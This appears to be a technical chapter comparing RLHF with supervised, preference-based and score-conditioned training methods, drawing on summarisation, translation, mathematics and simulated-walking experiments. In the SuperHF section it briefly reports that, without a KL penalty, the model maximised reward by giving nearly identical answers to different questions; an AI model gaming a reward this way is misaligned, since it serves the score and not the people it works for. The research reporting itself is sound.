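To see whether the models had learned something general about summarising, Stiennon and colleagues applied them to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The fine-tuning on Reddit posts had included no news summaries. Labellers rated the summaries' overall quality from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average quality |
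|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Reddit summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit posts, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
| Imitation of news summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger model imitating news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

RLHF transferred to news much better than imitation did, and did nearly as well as a model trained on the news summaries themselves. OpenAI claimed that its RLHF model even beat the human references after controlling for length. That is harder to establish for news than for Reddit, because the RLHF model's summaries averaged only a little over half the length of the references, leaving few of equal length to compare.

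The lower rows show a problem with the baseline. Labellers rated the first three sentences of an article above the human summary, and correcting for length reduced this advantage but didn't remove it. The researchers looked at 143 articles and found 20 where the opening sentences had won by at least three points. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, it contained information that wasn't in the article. The summaries were "highlights" from the news sites, written to accompany the articles. A model that imitated them perfectly would therefore learn to include facts that aren't in the article.

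T5 had no quality labels, yet it scored higher than the references it had learned to imitate. This may be partly because it searched for highly probable text, and the unsupported facts in any one human summary are hard to predict from the article. It also copied more, which reduces the risk of inventing things. About 69 per cent of its word pairs followed the article's wording, compared with 37 per cent for the human references. Imitation alone can therefore beat the average example when the examples contain errors that the model doesn't reproduce.

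The Reddit reference summaries also contain human errors. In one example, a young man wrote about three dates with a girl and his growing doubts about whether she saw it as a relationship. His own summary described their feelings as "obviously mutual", and a labeller gave it a 4 for accuracy. The summaries from both RLHF models got a 7. Results like this are good evidence that a model can summarise a post more faithfully than its author did, but a careful human editor would have caught the same mistake.

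### The people who judged the models

Soon after the work appeared, a critic on an online forum objected that the final evaluators seemed to be the same people who had supplied the training comparisons. If so, the main result is unsurprising, because a model trained on the evaluators' own preferences should please them more than one trained only on Reddit summaries.

The objection appears to be right about the procedure, since Stiennon and colleagues describe only one pool of labellers. They answer it in part by arguing that the labellers' judgements weren't idiosyncratic. In the main evaluation, labellers agreed with the researchers 73 per cent of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. But the researchers had trained the labellers to apply their criteria, corrected them when they disagreed and dismissed the weakest performers. The agreement therefore shows that the model met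 a standard the researchers had successfully taught, but not how readers outside the project would judge the summaries.

The overlap matters less for a comparison between RLHF and score-conditioning, because both methods learn what the labellers like and would have the same advantage over imitation. It matters more for the claim that the models beat human writers, because the Reddit users were writing for other Reddit users and had never seen the labellers' instructions. The labellers' verdict also cannot show that a summary is better than they are able to judge.

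The same critic complained that OpenAI had combined two nearly independent ideas: collecting people's preferences, and using reinforcement learning to act on them. The critic wanted to know how well supervised learning alone would work with quality annotations added to the Reddit summaries. Steiner made the same suggestion the following year.

### Training on good and bad summaries together

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, ran an experiment close to the one the critic had asked for. Their method puts a bad output and a good output into a single training example, with a phrase marking each as bad or good. After a Reddit post, for example, the text might be "a bad summary is:" followed by the summary the labeller rejected, then "a good summary is:" followed by the one the labeller preferred. Other examples reverse the order or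 use different wording, such as "a better summary is:".

The model learns to predict the words of the summaries but not the labels, which serve only as input. Because the second summary often resembles the first, the model could lower its error by copying, so Liu and colleagues hid up to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens at random. To get a summary from the trained model, a user enters a new post with the word "Good".

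This is a score-conditioned model with two possible scores, except that while learning to write a good summary, it can often see a worse one for the same post. With the flatmate post, it might see "My flatmate owes me money" labelled as bad, then have to predict the summary that mentions the tickets and the lease. The pair shows that the labeller cared about the missing detail. A model that sees the two summaries in separate examples has to learn this from many different posts.

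Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and models from another open family called OPT. They combined OpenAI's summary comparisons with two other collections of human preferences, covering answers to questions and conversations with an assistant. They compared their method with five alternatives:

- the original model without fine-tuning;
- imitation of the preferred outputs;
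- the same imitation, with an added penalty for producing the rejected outputs;
- conditional training, in which each output has a single "good" or "bad" tag;
- RLHF with PPO.

Seventy-five labellers compared summaries for accuracy, coherence and coverage, and could declare a tie. The table shows results averaged across the three criteria, and its last column excludes ties.

| Rival method | Rival preferred | Tie | Chain of Hindsight preferred | Its share of decided comparisons |
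|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 19.9% | 22.6% | 57.5% | 74% |
| Imitation of preferred outputs | 28.2% | 27.9% | 44.0% | 61% |
| Imitation with penalty | 21.4% | 17.0% | 61.7% | 74% |
| Conditional training | 29.6% | 28.2% | 42.3% | 59% |
| RLHF | 30.8% | 24.0% | 45.3% | 60% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that their method, Chain of Hindsight, substantially outperforms RLHF. It did beat the RLHF model they trained, but that model may have been weak. In their table, Chain of Hindsight won about 60 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, whether it was compared with RLHF, conditional training or plain imitation of good outputs. If those three methods were about equally good, RLHF gained almost nothing over imitation, whereas in OpenAI's experiment it gained a lot.

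There are two likely explanations. One is that Liu and colleagues' supervised models had better examples to imitate. OpenAI's had copied the reference summaries, good and bad alike, whereas theirs were trained on outputs that labellers had preferred, some of which came from OpenAI's RLHF models. The other is that their PPO training worked less well than it could have. They reported tuning it for the best possible results, but PPO is hard to get right, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of RLHF, lists unstable training among the method's practical difficulties. A direct comparison with the summaries from OpenAI's RLHF models would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Liu and colleagues didn't make one. Their human evaluation also left out the reference summaries, so it shows which training method produced better summaries on average, but not whether any method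 beat the average human example.

The conditional model is the most relevant to Steiner because it uses a single tag, making it the plainest version of his proposal. It did about as well against Chain of Hindsight as RLHF did. This was also true in conversations, where Chain of Hindsight beat the conditional model by 14.7 percentage points and RLHF by 13.5. The evidence is indirect because nobody compared the conditional model with RLHF head to head. The ratings also come without margins of error. But the results are what one would expect if supervised learning with quality labels could roughly match a modest RLHF system.

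RLHF ranked second on the automatic ROUGE scores, with conditional training close behind. ROUGE measures similarity to the reference summary, so it is poor at detecting a summary that improves on the reference. In OpenAI's experiment, labellers strongly preferred the RLHF models, even though those models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised ones. When two summaries came from the same RLHF model, ROUGE matched the labellers' preferences about half the time, which is no better than chance.

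Liu and colleagues didn't correct for length, so it may have affected the human ratings too. Their method's biggest advantage over RLHF was in coverage (20.3 points), which is easier to achieve in a longer summary. Its advantage in accuracy was only 6.9 points.

When the researchers replaced the varied phrases with plain "good" and "bad" labels, 74 per cent of comparisons between the two versions were ties, so the wording contributed little. With small models, the method did slightly worse than imitation, and it overtook imitation only as the models grew. Perhaps a small model can't identify what distinguishes the two summaries in a pair, in which case the extra text only hinders it.

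### Asking for a better summary, or for a particular score

The word "Good" has the same limitation as the tags Korbak and colleagues used, since a user can't ask for anything above it. But a model trained on thousands of paired examples, each with a worse summary followed by a better one, might improve on any summary it is given, including a good one.

In a small additional experiment, Liu and colleagues asked their Chain of Hindsight model and an RLHF model for a summary, then for an improved version, then for a further improvement. The Chain of Hindsight model's summaries got better at each step. The RLHF model's first summary scored high, but the model failed to improve on it. The comparison gave Chain of Hindsight an advantage, because only its training examples had the same form as the requests.

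This comes closer than the main experiment to what Steiner hoped for, because "better than this one" is a relative request with no fixed upper limit. However, the experiment measured improvement over the model's own first attempt, so a model could improve twice, from a 5 to a 7, without leaving the training range.

Numerical scores would allow a more precise request. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) places several reward scores in the prompt and then uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For the flatmate post, one number might describe accuracy and another brevity. A reader who wants the concert tickets mentioned can then ask the same model for more detail than a reader who wants only the question. Given how much each quality matters to someone, the method works out which combination of scores to request. It aims for the Pareto frontier, the set of outputs where no quality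 can improve without another getting worse.

Yang and colleagues reported that the method worked for both language models and image generators, using about a tenth of the computing time of a reinforcement-learning method with several objectives. But a model could match a user's priorities across every trade-off found in the data and still write nothing better than the best example summary of each kind. The method adds to Steiner's case mainly by showing that conditioning on numbers is practical and takes little computing time at the scale of modern language models.

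The other summarisation experiments described here don't test requests for scores above the training range, because OpenAI's summarisers don't take a score as input and Chain of Hindsight takes only words.

### Supervised losses without a requested score

Two other methods learn from preferences without reinforcement learning, and both are now part of the debate over whether RLHF is necessary. They use the comparisons to change how likely the model is to write each kind of summary. The trained model then writes the preferred kind every time, without the score that Steiner's method adds to the input.

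*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, starts from the earlier formula for the best RLHF policy, π\*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is awkward to calculate, but it depends only on the post. When two summaries of the same post are compared, it cancels out. One can therefore put the difference between the first terms into the reward model's loss and train the summariser directly:

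loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)))

As before, *y₁* is the preferred summary and *y₂* the rejected one. Suppose that β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred summary and halved that of the rejected one. The difference inside σ is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, so the model implicitly predicts that readers will choose the preferred summary 53 per cent of the time. If they choose it more often than that, training will push the two probabilities further apart.

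DPO pursues the same goal as RLHF with KL regularisation, but uses a fixed set of comparisons and a loss like those used in supervised classification. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods, including PPO, with very little tuning. GPT-4 judged part of the evaluation, and the win rates changed with the wording of its prompt. The researchers also left open whether a slight decline in performance late in training was overoptimisation.

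Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, worked on the same Reddit posts as OpenAI. Their method starts from a supervised model and adjusts the probabilities of summaries that people have compared. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains in its survey of such methods, the loss has two parts. With a ranking loss, it can be written as

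loss = max(0, δ − log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x)) − λ log π(y_ref | x)

The first part penalises the model until the preferred summary is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one. If δ is 1, the penalty disappears once the preferred summary is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely. The second part, weighted by λ, is ordinary imitation of a target summary, which keeps the model from drifting too far.

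Zhao and colleagues found that their method significantly improved on supervised fine-tuning in both human and automatic evaluations, and they described it as competitive with the PPO approach used in earlier work. They also showed that it could learn from comparisons of summaries written by a different model, which matters because the outputs in a fixed dataset always come from a source other than the model being trained.

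These results support a broad reading of Steiner's claim, that one can get RLHF-like summaries without reinforcement learning, but not the specific mechanism he had in mind. A DPO model has no target score that a user can raise from 7 to 8, and its success isn't evidence that a network has learned quality as a scale along which it could move. Both studies measure improvement over ordinary fine-tuned models or equality with RLHF, so they concern typical outputs, as OpenAI's main result does.

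### New inputs and varied outputs

Besides average quality on familiar posts, these methods can be compared on how well they summarise unfamiliar material and how varied their summaries are, since users sometimes want several to choose from.

The clearest evidence on unfamiliar material is OpenAI's news experiment, in which RLHF transferred much better than imitation. *RLHF Deciphered* likewise describes RLHF models as generalising well to new prompts, but notes that the literature lacked a comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and supervised fine-tuning change with scale. None of this shows how a score-conditioned summariser would transfer, because OpenAI's supervised model was trained without quality labels.

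However, the survey reports that RLHF models favour a narrow range of outputs and that their stated probabilities can become a less reliable guide to whether they are right. OpenAI used a KL penalty partly to keep its summariser from settling on a single type of answer.

Labeller agreement in OpenAI's experiment is consistent with this narrowing. Labellers comparing two summaries of the same post agreed with one another about 71 per cent of the time when both came from the larger supervised model, and about 60 per cent of the time, with a wide margin of error, when both came from the larger RLHF model. The most likely reason is that the RLHF model's summaries were closer to each other in quality, which made them harder to rank.

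In theory, conditioning should preserve more variety because it stays closer to what people wrote, which is also why it often improves quality less.

### Machine translation

Translation is a useful comparison because researchers in that field have long used separate models to estimate quality. A translation system normally searches for the translation it assigns the highest probability. This works well only if probable translations are also good, and often they aren't. The usual remedy, called reranking, is to generate many candidates and use a quality-estimation model to select one. This is best-of-N applied to translation, and it has the same drawback of requiring a lot of computation for every sentence.

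Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, trained a translation model to estimate the quality of its own output. Its translations improved at least as much as they would have with reranking, although the model generated only one translation at a time.

That result supports the reasoning behind score-conditioning, because a single model gained the benefit of reranking, which normally needs a second model and many candidates. Again, the claim is about the average output. Reranking can only choose from what the translation model already produces, so matching or modestly beating it doesn't show that the score-conditioned model has surpassed the best translations in its training data.

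Work on translation also shows why a model might have difficulty learning such a filter. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) tested a model that estimates quality token by token, as a translation is being written. On English-to-German translations, its estimates correlated twice as strongly with human ratings as the translation model's own probabilities did. Models that scored the finished translation did better still. A reranker also scores finished text, whereas a score-conditioned model must choose each word before the rest of the sentence has been written.

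## Why training on the model's own fresh samples helps

The reward model in RLHF is trained by supervised learning, and the reinforcement stage collects no new human judgements. It is therefore puzzling that RLHF would produce a better summariser than a method such as DPO, which learns directly from the same judgements.

RLHF differs from DPO and score-conditioning in several ways. It uses a separate judge, while the other methods store learned information about quality in the writer itself. It trains the writer on outputs the writer has just produced (on-policy data), while the others use a fixed dataset. It also adjusts the writer with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO. Supervised learning can also use a separate judge and fresh samples, so Steiner's side of the argument depends on how much of the benefit comes from the algorithm.

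### Why the methods ought to tie

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with an argument that training by way of a reward model should gain nothing. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on a dataset can add information about whatever produced it. A reward model therefore contains at most the information in the readers' comparisons. Its score for a fresh summary adds none, because no reader has seen that summary.

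They also proved that the two routes lead to the same model under ideal conditions. Any language model can double as a reward model if its score for a summary is the logarithm of the summary's probability:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

Leaving out the starting model for simplicity, a method like DPO looks for the language model whose scores best fit the readers' choices. RLHF looks for the best-fitting reward model, then for the best policy under that reward. With β at 1 and a bonus for variety in place of the KL penalty, the earlier formula for that policy becomes

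π\*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Suppose the possible reward models are exactly the log-probabilities of language models. The best-fitting reward is then log π̂ for some language model π̂, and exponentiating it in RLHF gives π̂ again, the same model the direct method would have found. If the comparisons imply that the sharp summary of the flatmate post should be three times as likely as the vague one, the reward model scores the sharp summary log 3 higher, and the exponential turns that difference back into a factor of three.

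### A comparison with the same training algorithm

In practice, the methods don't perform equally well. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues used OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and the DPO loss for both methods, so that a difference between PPO and DPO could not affect the result.

The offline method applied DPO to the human comparisons. For the online method, the researchers trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model. The summariser then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The number of training steps and all other settings were the same for both methods.

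With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about that size when the researchers used fewer of the comparisons. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, with no new human data. Neither method used PPO, so a reinforcement update cannot explain the gap.

More practice isn't the explanation either. When the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts used for online training, the win rate barely changed.

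In another test, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the original supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. Training on fresh samples from that model was now no better than offline DPO, since the samples only repeated the kind of summary already in the data. Training on fresh samples from the DPO-trained model still improved results. This suggests that fresh samples help when the model has moved away from its original data and the judge can rank its new outputs.

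### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to judging being easier than generating. A model might be able to judge a summary of the flatmate post just by checking that it mentions the tickets and includes the question, but to write one it has to choose every word. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones, so the same comparisons may be enough for a model to learn to judge summaries well but not to write them well.

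The paper illustrates this with a maze. A judge can learn to recognise a successful route from some examples of paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell, which takes far more data. Once the judge is trained, the policy can learn those turns from the judge's rankings of fresh samples. In effect, the online method searches only among policies that would be best according to some simple judge, while the offline method searches among all policies.

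Judging summaries does seem easy to learn. A reward model much smaller than the summariser picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one as large as the summariser, and a much larger one was not clearly better.

The explanation also implies that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways. They first asked for summaries only two words long, which makes writing almost as simple as judging, and online training raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They next replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that counts shared words only if they come in the same order. A perfect judge would need to know every reference summary, and anyone who knew those could copy them out. With these labels, online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly,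 so the model had not reached its limit.

Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. One two-word summary can't be much better than another. And a reward model that has never seen a post's reference summary cannot predict ROUGE-L well, so its rankings of fresh samples would be unreliable under almost any theory. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against its rivals.

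### Quality learned inside the writer

DPO still has a reward model, because the β log(π/π₀) in its loss serves as an implicit one. An explicit reward model scores the finished summary by converting it into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and taking a weighted sum of them. Even when the two share the same network, data and loss, the implicit model usually ranks unfamiliar outputs less accurately. Swamy and colleagues found this in their own experiments and counted it as support for their hypothesis.

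In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) disputed that step. They trained both kinds of judge to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit judge ranked 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit one, but it produced no correct routes when used as a generator.

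A model can learn to score an output highly while almost never producing it, because the implicit score depends on how much the output's probability has changed since the start of training. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to two in a billion, the route's score goes up, but the model will still almost never write it. Learning to judge this way doesn't require learning to generate, so the difficulty of generating cannot be what makes implicit judges inaccurate.

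Razin and colleagues traced the inaccuracy to the implicit judges' dependence on exact wording. A language model spreads its probability over all the words that could come next, so making one word more likely makes the others less likely, including its synonyms. They trained both kinds of judge to prefer a few phrases expressing agreement with a statement over a few expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit judges ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit ones were right about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing.

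In more realistic tests, the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed. The table shows the accuracy of judges trained on comparisons of general chat responses, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Test material | Explicit judge | Implicit judge |
|---|---|---|
| Similar chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

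So explicit judges work better with new wording, but not necessarily with new subjects. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap between judging and writing may still help explain why RLHF models outperform DPO models, but they suggest that DPO's sensitivity to wording could also be a cause.

A score-conditioned model also holds its judge inside the writer. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x) = log p(s | x, y) − log p(s | x)

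The last term is the same for every summary of a post, so the left-hand side ranks summaries by their chance of earning score *s*. If this implicit judge has the same weakness as DPO's, the model might learn the phrases that earned 7s in the data and miss other ways a summary can be equally good. Razin and colleagues didn't test score-conditioned models. These train on a different loss, so the weakness may be milder in them.

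### Sampling, scoring and retraining

Supervised learning needs both a separate judge and fresh samples, and it can use them if it runs in a loop. Swamy and colleagues point out, in the course of another proof, that rewarding all of a model's own samples equally shouldn't change the model. Differences in the scores therefore have to determine how the model changes.

The simplest loop is SuperHF, from Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023). They suspected that the reward model was the essential part of RLHF and that PPO was dispensable. Their model writes a batch of answers to a question, typically 16. A reward model scores them and the program keeps the best one. The model then takes one training step on

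loss = KL(p̃ ‖ π) + β · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where p̃ stands for the selected answers. The first term is ordinary imitation of those answers, and the second keeps the model close to its starting point π₀. The next batch comes from the updated model.

Mukobi and colleagues compared this method, SuperHF, with PPO on question answering, using versions of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA. When training started from a version that could already follow instructions, SuperHF earned a clearly higher reward than PPO, as scored by a second reward model trained on different questions. SuperHF also raised the reward more often. Over about 100 trial runs with different settings, 85 per cent of the SuperHF runs raised it, compared with 15 per cent of the PPO runs. SuperHF took about six times as long to train, but the researchers had spent months tuning PPO.

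The evidence that SuperHF's answers were better is weaker. GPT-4 gave SuperHF the highest overall rating of eight models, but in direct comparisons it preferred the answers of a model trained only to imitate human-preferred answers to SuperHF's. It also preferred Alpaca's answers to that model's, and SuperHF's to Alpaca's. Without the KL term, SuperHF got its highest rewards by giving nearly the same answer to different questions.

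### How the training range moves

To see what repetition adds, suppose a summary of the flatmate post earns one point for each of ten good features, such as mentioning the tickets or asking the question. People include each feature half the time, so they average 5 points, but no summary includes more than seven features. A model trained on these summaries learns how common each feature is but not the limit of seven, so it includes each one independently with probability 0.5. About 5 per cent of its summaries then score 8 or more, higher than any human summary.

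In each round, the model writes four summaries per post, an accurate judge picks the best, and the model learns to include each feature as often as the winning summaries do.

| Rounds completed | Average grade | Share graded 8 or higher | Average grade of the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 29% | 8.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 70% | 9.3 |

At the start, a request for an 8 was outside the training range. After one round, many of the new training examples are 8s, and the model can learn from them as it once learned from 7s. The score requested in each round is only a little higher than the model usually achieves, and the judge checks whether the output reaches it.

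Part of this gain comes from filtering. If the model had copied the winners' distribution exactly, two rounds of picking the best of four would equal one round of picking the best of 16, with an average of 7.7. The rest of the gain, from 7.7 to 8.1, comes from recombining features that the winners had separately. The loop also needs fewer samples, since three rounds with exact copying would match the best of 64 while writing only 12 summaries per post.

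The example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the model has not learned the ceiling of seven. If it had, it would never write an 8 and the loop would stop. The second is that the judge will rate an 8 above a 7, even though a reward model trained on the original summaries would have seen nothing above a 7.

### Loops with a requested score

SuperHF throws away the losing answers. Quark, a method that Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) built partly on the Decision Transformer, keeps them and labels them, which makes it a score-conditioned model in a loop:

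1. The model writes text for a set of prompts, and a scorer grades it.
2. The program adds the results to a pool, sorts the whole pool by score and divides it into five equal groups, each with its own tag.
3. The model trains on text from all five groups with the tag as an input, under a KL penalty.
4. The model writes new text with the top tag, and the cycle repeats.

Each tag ranks a sample relative to the rest of the pool. In the flatmate example, a 7 might start in the top fifth and drop to a lower fifth once the model has written enough 8s and 9s. The top tag therefore comes to mean something better over time, while a fixed tag like "good" keeps the same meaning.

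Lu and colleagues used Quark to make GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, less toxic. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and measured how often at least one was toxic. The figure was 52 per cent for ordinary GPT-2, 4.4 per cent for PPO and 3.5 per cent for Quark. On story-writing prompts unlike those in training, the figures were 61, 4.8 and 1.8 per cent. Quark's text was also more fluent than PPO's by an automatic measure. However, the toxicity scorer was the same one that had supplied the training scores. Human raters comparing Quark with PPO found neither less toxic than the other overall on the first set of prompts, but favoured Quark on the story prompts.

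*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tags with written comments. Its feedback-conditional policy learns to answer a problem given a comment such as "correct and clear" or "incoherent and incomplete". In the offline stage, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 answers mathematics problems, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, comments on the answers, and Qwen2.5 trains on the answers paired with the comments. In the online stage, Qwen2.5 answers new problems with a favourable comment in its input. GPT-5-nano comments on what Qwen2.5 wrote, and Qwen2.5 trains on its answer paired with the new comment. If the model was asked for a clear answer and wrote a muddled one, it learns that answer as an example of a muddled answer. Srivastava and colleagues' game-playing agents had learned from the same kind of correction.

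The online comparison was with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. GPT-5-nano supplied the scores for GRPO too.

| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 27.0% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 30.4% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline | 28.8% |
| Feedback-conditional, then online | 38.7% |
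| GRPO from the base model | 38.4% |

The offline stage, which is closest to what Steiner described, added less than 2 points and did worse than simply filtering for correct answers. The online stage added another 10 and brought the method level with GRPO. Some of that gain may have come from the extra training and the new comments from GPT-5-nano rather than from the freshness of the samples. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the judge had no information beyond the original comparisons. The online result was also sensitive to settings, reaching only 35.3 per cent when the model made one update per round instead of four, on a smaller batch of problems.

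The model had learned to use the comments. On one test, it got 68.5 per cent of the problems right when given a favourable comment and 17.1 per cent when given a damning one, against 63.8 per cent for the base model. Training on bad answers therefore did little harm to its good ones. But the same sensitivity can cause problems over repeated rounds of training. When the favourable comments included praise for concision, the answers got shorter each round and training became unstable, so the researchers had to remove those comments. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on criticism may also learn to follow mistaken criticism.

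Whether these loops count as supervised learning depends partly on the definition. Every update trains the model to predict a given target, as supervised learning does, but Lu and colleagues describe Quark as reinforcement learning because the model generates its own data and a reward guides it. Luo and colleagues argue that interaction with an environment is the essence of reinforcement learning, whatever the algorithm. On that view, Steiner was right that PPO is unnecessary, and Cotra was right that a fixed set of examples is not enough.

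### Does supervised training only memorise?

A related dispute concerns what happens when the task changes after training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), using the same 11-billion-parameter model for both. In one task, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, given as compass points during training and as "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule each time. The table gives performance under the new rules.

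| Task | Before this training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised training made the model worse, especially in navigation, where its accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 1.3 per cent. A drop that large probably means the model had stopped following the new instructions altogether.

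But the experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title, because the two methods differed in much more than how they updated the model. The supervised models imitated fixed solutions, while the reinforcement-learning models wrote their own answers and could revise them after a program checked each one. Chu and colleagues found that more rounds of checking led to better generalisation. They also needed some supervised training first, to make the model's output consistent enough for reinforcement learning to work.

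The loops combine supervised updates with the model's own samples, and they show no such collapse. Luo and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then tested how well it followed unrelated instructions. The base model scored 36.8 per cent, the feedback-conditional model 39.0 and the GRPO-trained model 38.5. Mukobi and colleagues also found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense. These tests are less severe than reversing a rule the model has just practised, but the results suggest that much of the damage comes from training a model on fixed answers written by others. The model already tends to produce answers like its own samples, so learning from them should disturb its existing behaviour less.

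*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, also looks for the cause in the data. It accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better and proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the supervised examples. It also cites earlier work in which small models reasoned better after distillation (supervised training on a stronger model's answers) than after reinforcement learning. Distillation can greatly improve a weak model, but it requires a stronger model to copy, so its success doesn't show that a model can surpass the best examples it was given.

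## Asking for a score above every training example

Sampling loops can exceed their best original training example because a judge scores each new batch, and an output that scores 8 soon enters the data. Steiner hoped a model could learn from a fixed set of graded examples, none above a 7, and still produce an 8 on request. Researchers have tried versions of this with simulated robots, restaurant reviews and proteins, and the results vary widely with the task and the network's design.

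If the training scores stop at 7 and a user asks for an 8, quality may keep rising, so that the model writes an 8. Quality may instead level off, so that the model writes a 7 however high the requested score. It may also collapse, and the summary might turn out to be a 4, because the network never received an 8 as an input during training and so never learned how to respond to one. Levelling off only denies the user the hoped-for improvement, but collapse produces a worse summary than a request within the training range would have, and a user who can't grade the output may not notice.

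### A simulated walker asked to beat its data

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out these three possibilities and checked which ones existing models follow. Their main example was walker2d, a simulated walking task. They used the same three kinds of data as the Decision Transformer experiments: runs from a partly trained policy, runs from its earlier training, and a mix that includes expert runs.

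The Decision Transformer was compared with a simpler model called RvS. The Decision Transformer takes each target return, situation and action as a separate item, while RvS is a plain network that takes only the current situation and the target average reward per remaining step.

RvS performed well when asked for returns above the dataset's maximum if it was trained on the partly trained policy's data or the expert mix. When it was trained on the practice data, its performance dropped quickly once the requested return passed a certain point. Most of the practice data had low returns, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that it contained too little information about what a high request should mean. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady on all three datasets.

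Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer stays steady when given an unfamiliar return because it ignores the return. A transformer computes how much weight to give each item in its input, and the recent situations and actions are often enough to predict the next action. RvS can't ignore the return in this way, because the situation and the return enter the network together.

To test this, the researchers built a version of the Decision Transformer that combines each return and the situation beside it into a single item that the model cannot skip. The altered model followed the requested return closely, and its performance fell quickly when that return was higher than any in the data. This is good evidence for their explanation, since little else about the model had changed.

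The result is discouraging for Steiner, though, because the model that stayed reliable did so by ignoring the part of the input that was supposed to produce the improvement. Designs that tie a network's output closely to the command, like those of Srivastava and colleagues, help inside the training range, but the network's performance can collapse outside it.

### Training a model to level off

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first makes high-return games more common in training. The program sorts the recorded games into 20 groups by return and picks a group *b* with probability proportional to

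f(b) / (f(b) + λ) · exp(−(r_max − r(b)) / κ)

where f(b) is the share of games in the group, r(b) is their average return and r_max is the highest return in the data. The exponential favours groups near the top. A group whose average lies κ below the maximum gets about 37 per cent of the weight that it would get at the maximum. The fraction in front protects against relying on a handful of games. With λ at 0.01, the value used for walking tasks, it halves the weight of a group holding 1 per cent of the games and cuts that of a group holding 0.1 per cent to about a eleventh.

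The second part handles requests for scores above any in the data. The program takes games from the top 5 per cent, raises their return labels to at least the dataset's maximum, and penalises the network for departing from the actions in those games. This teaches the model to level off when asked for higher scores. With the flatmate summaries, it would mean relabelling some of the 7s as 8s and 9s, so that a user who asked for a 9 would get a 7.

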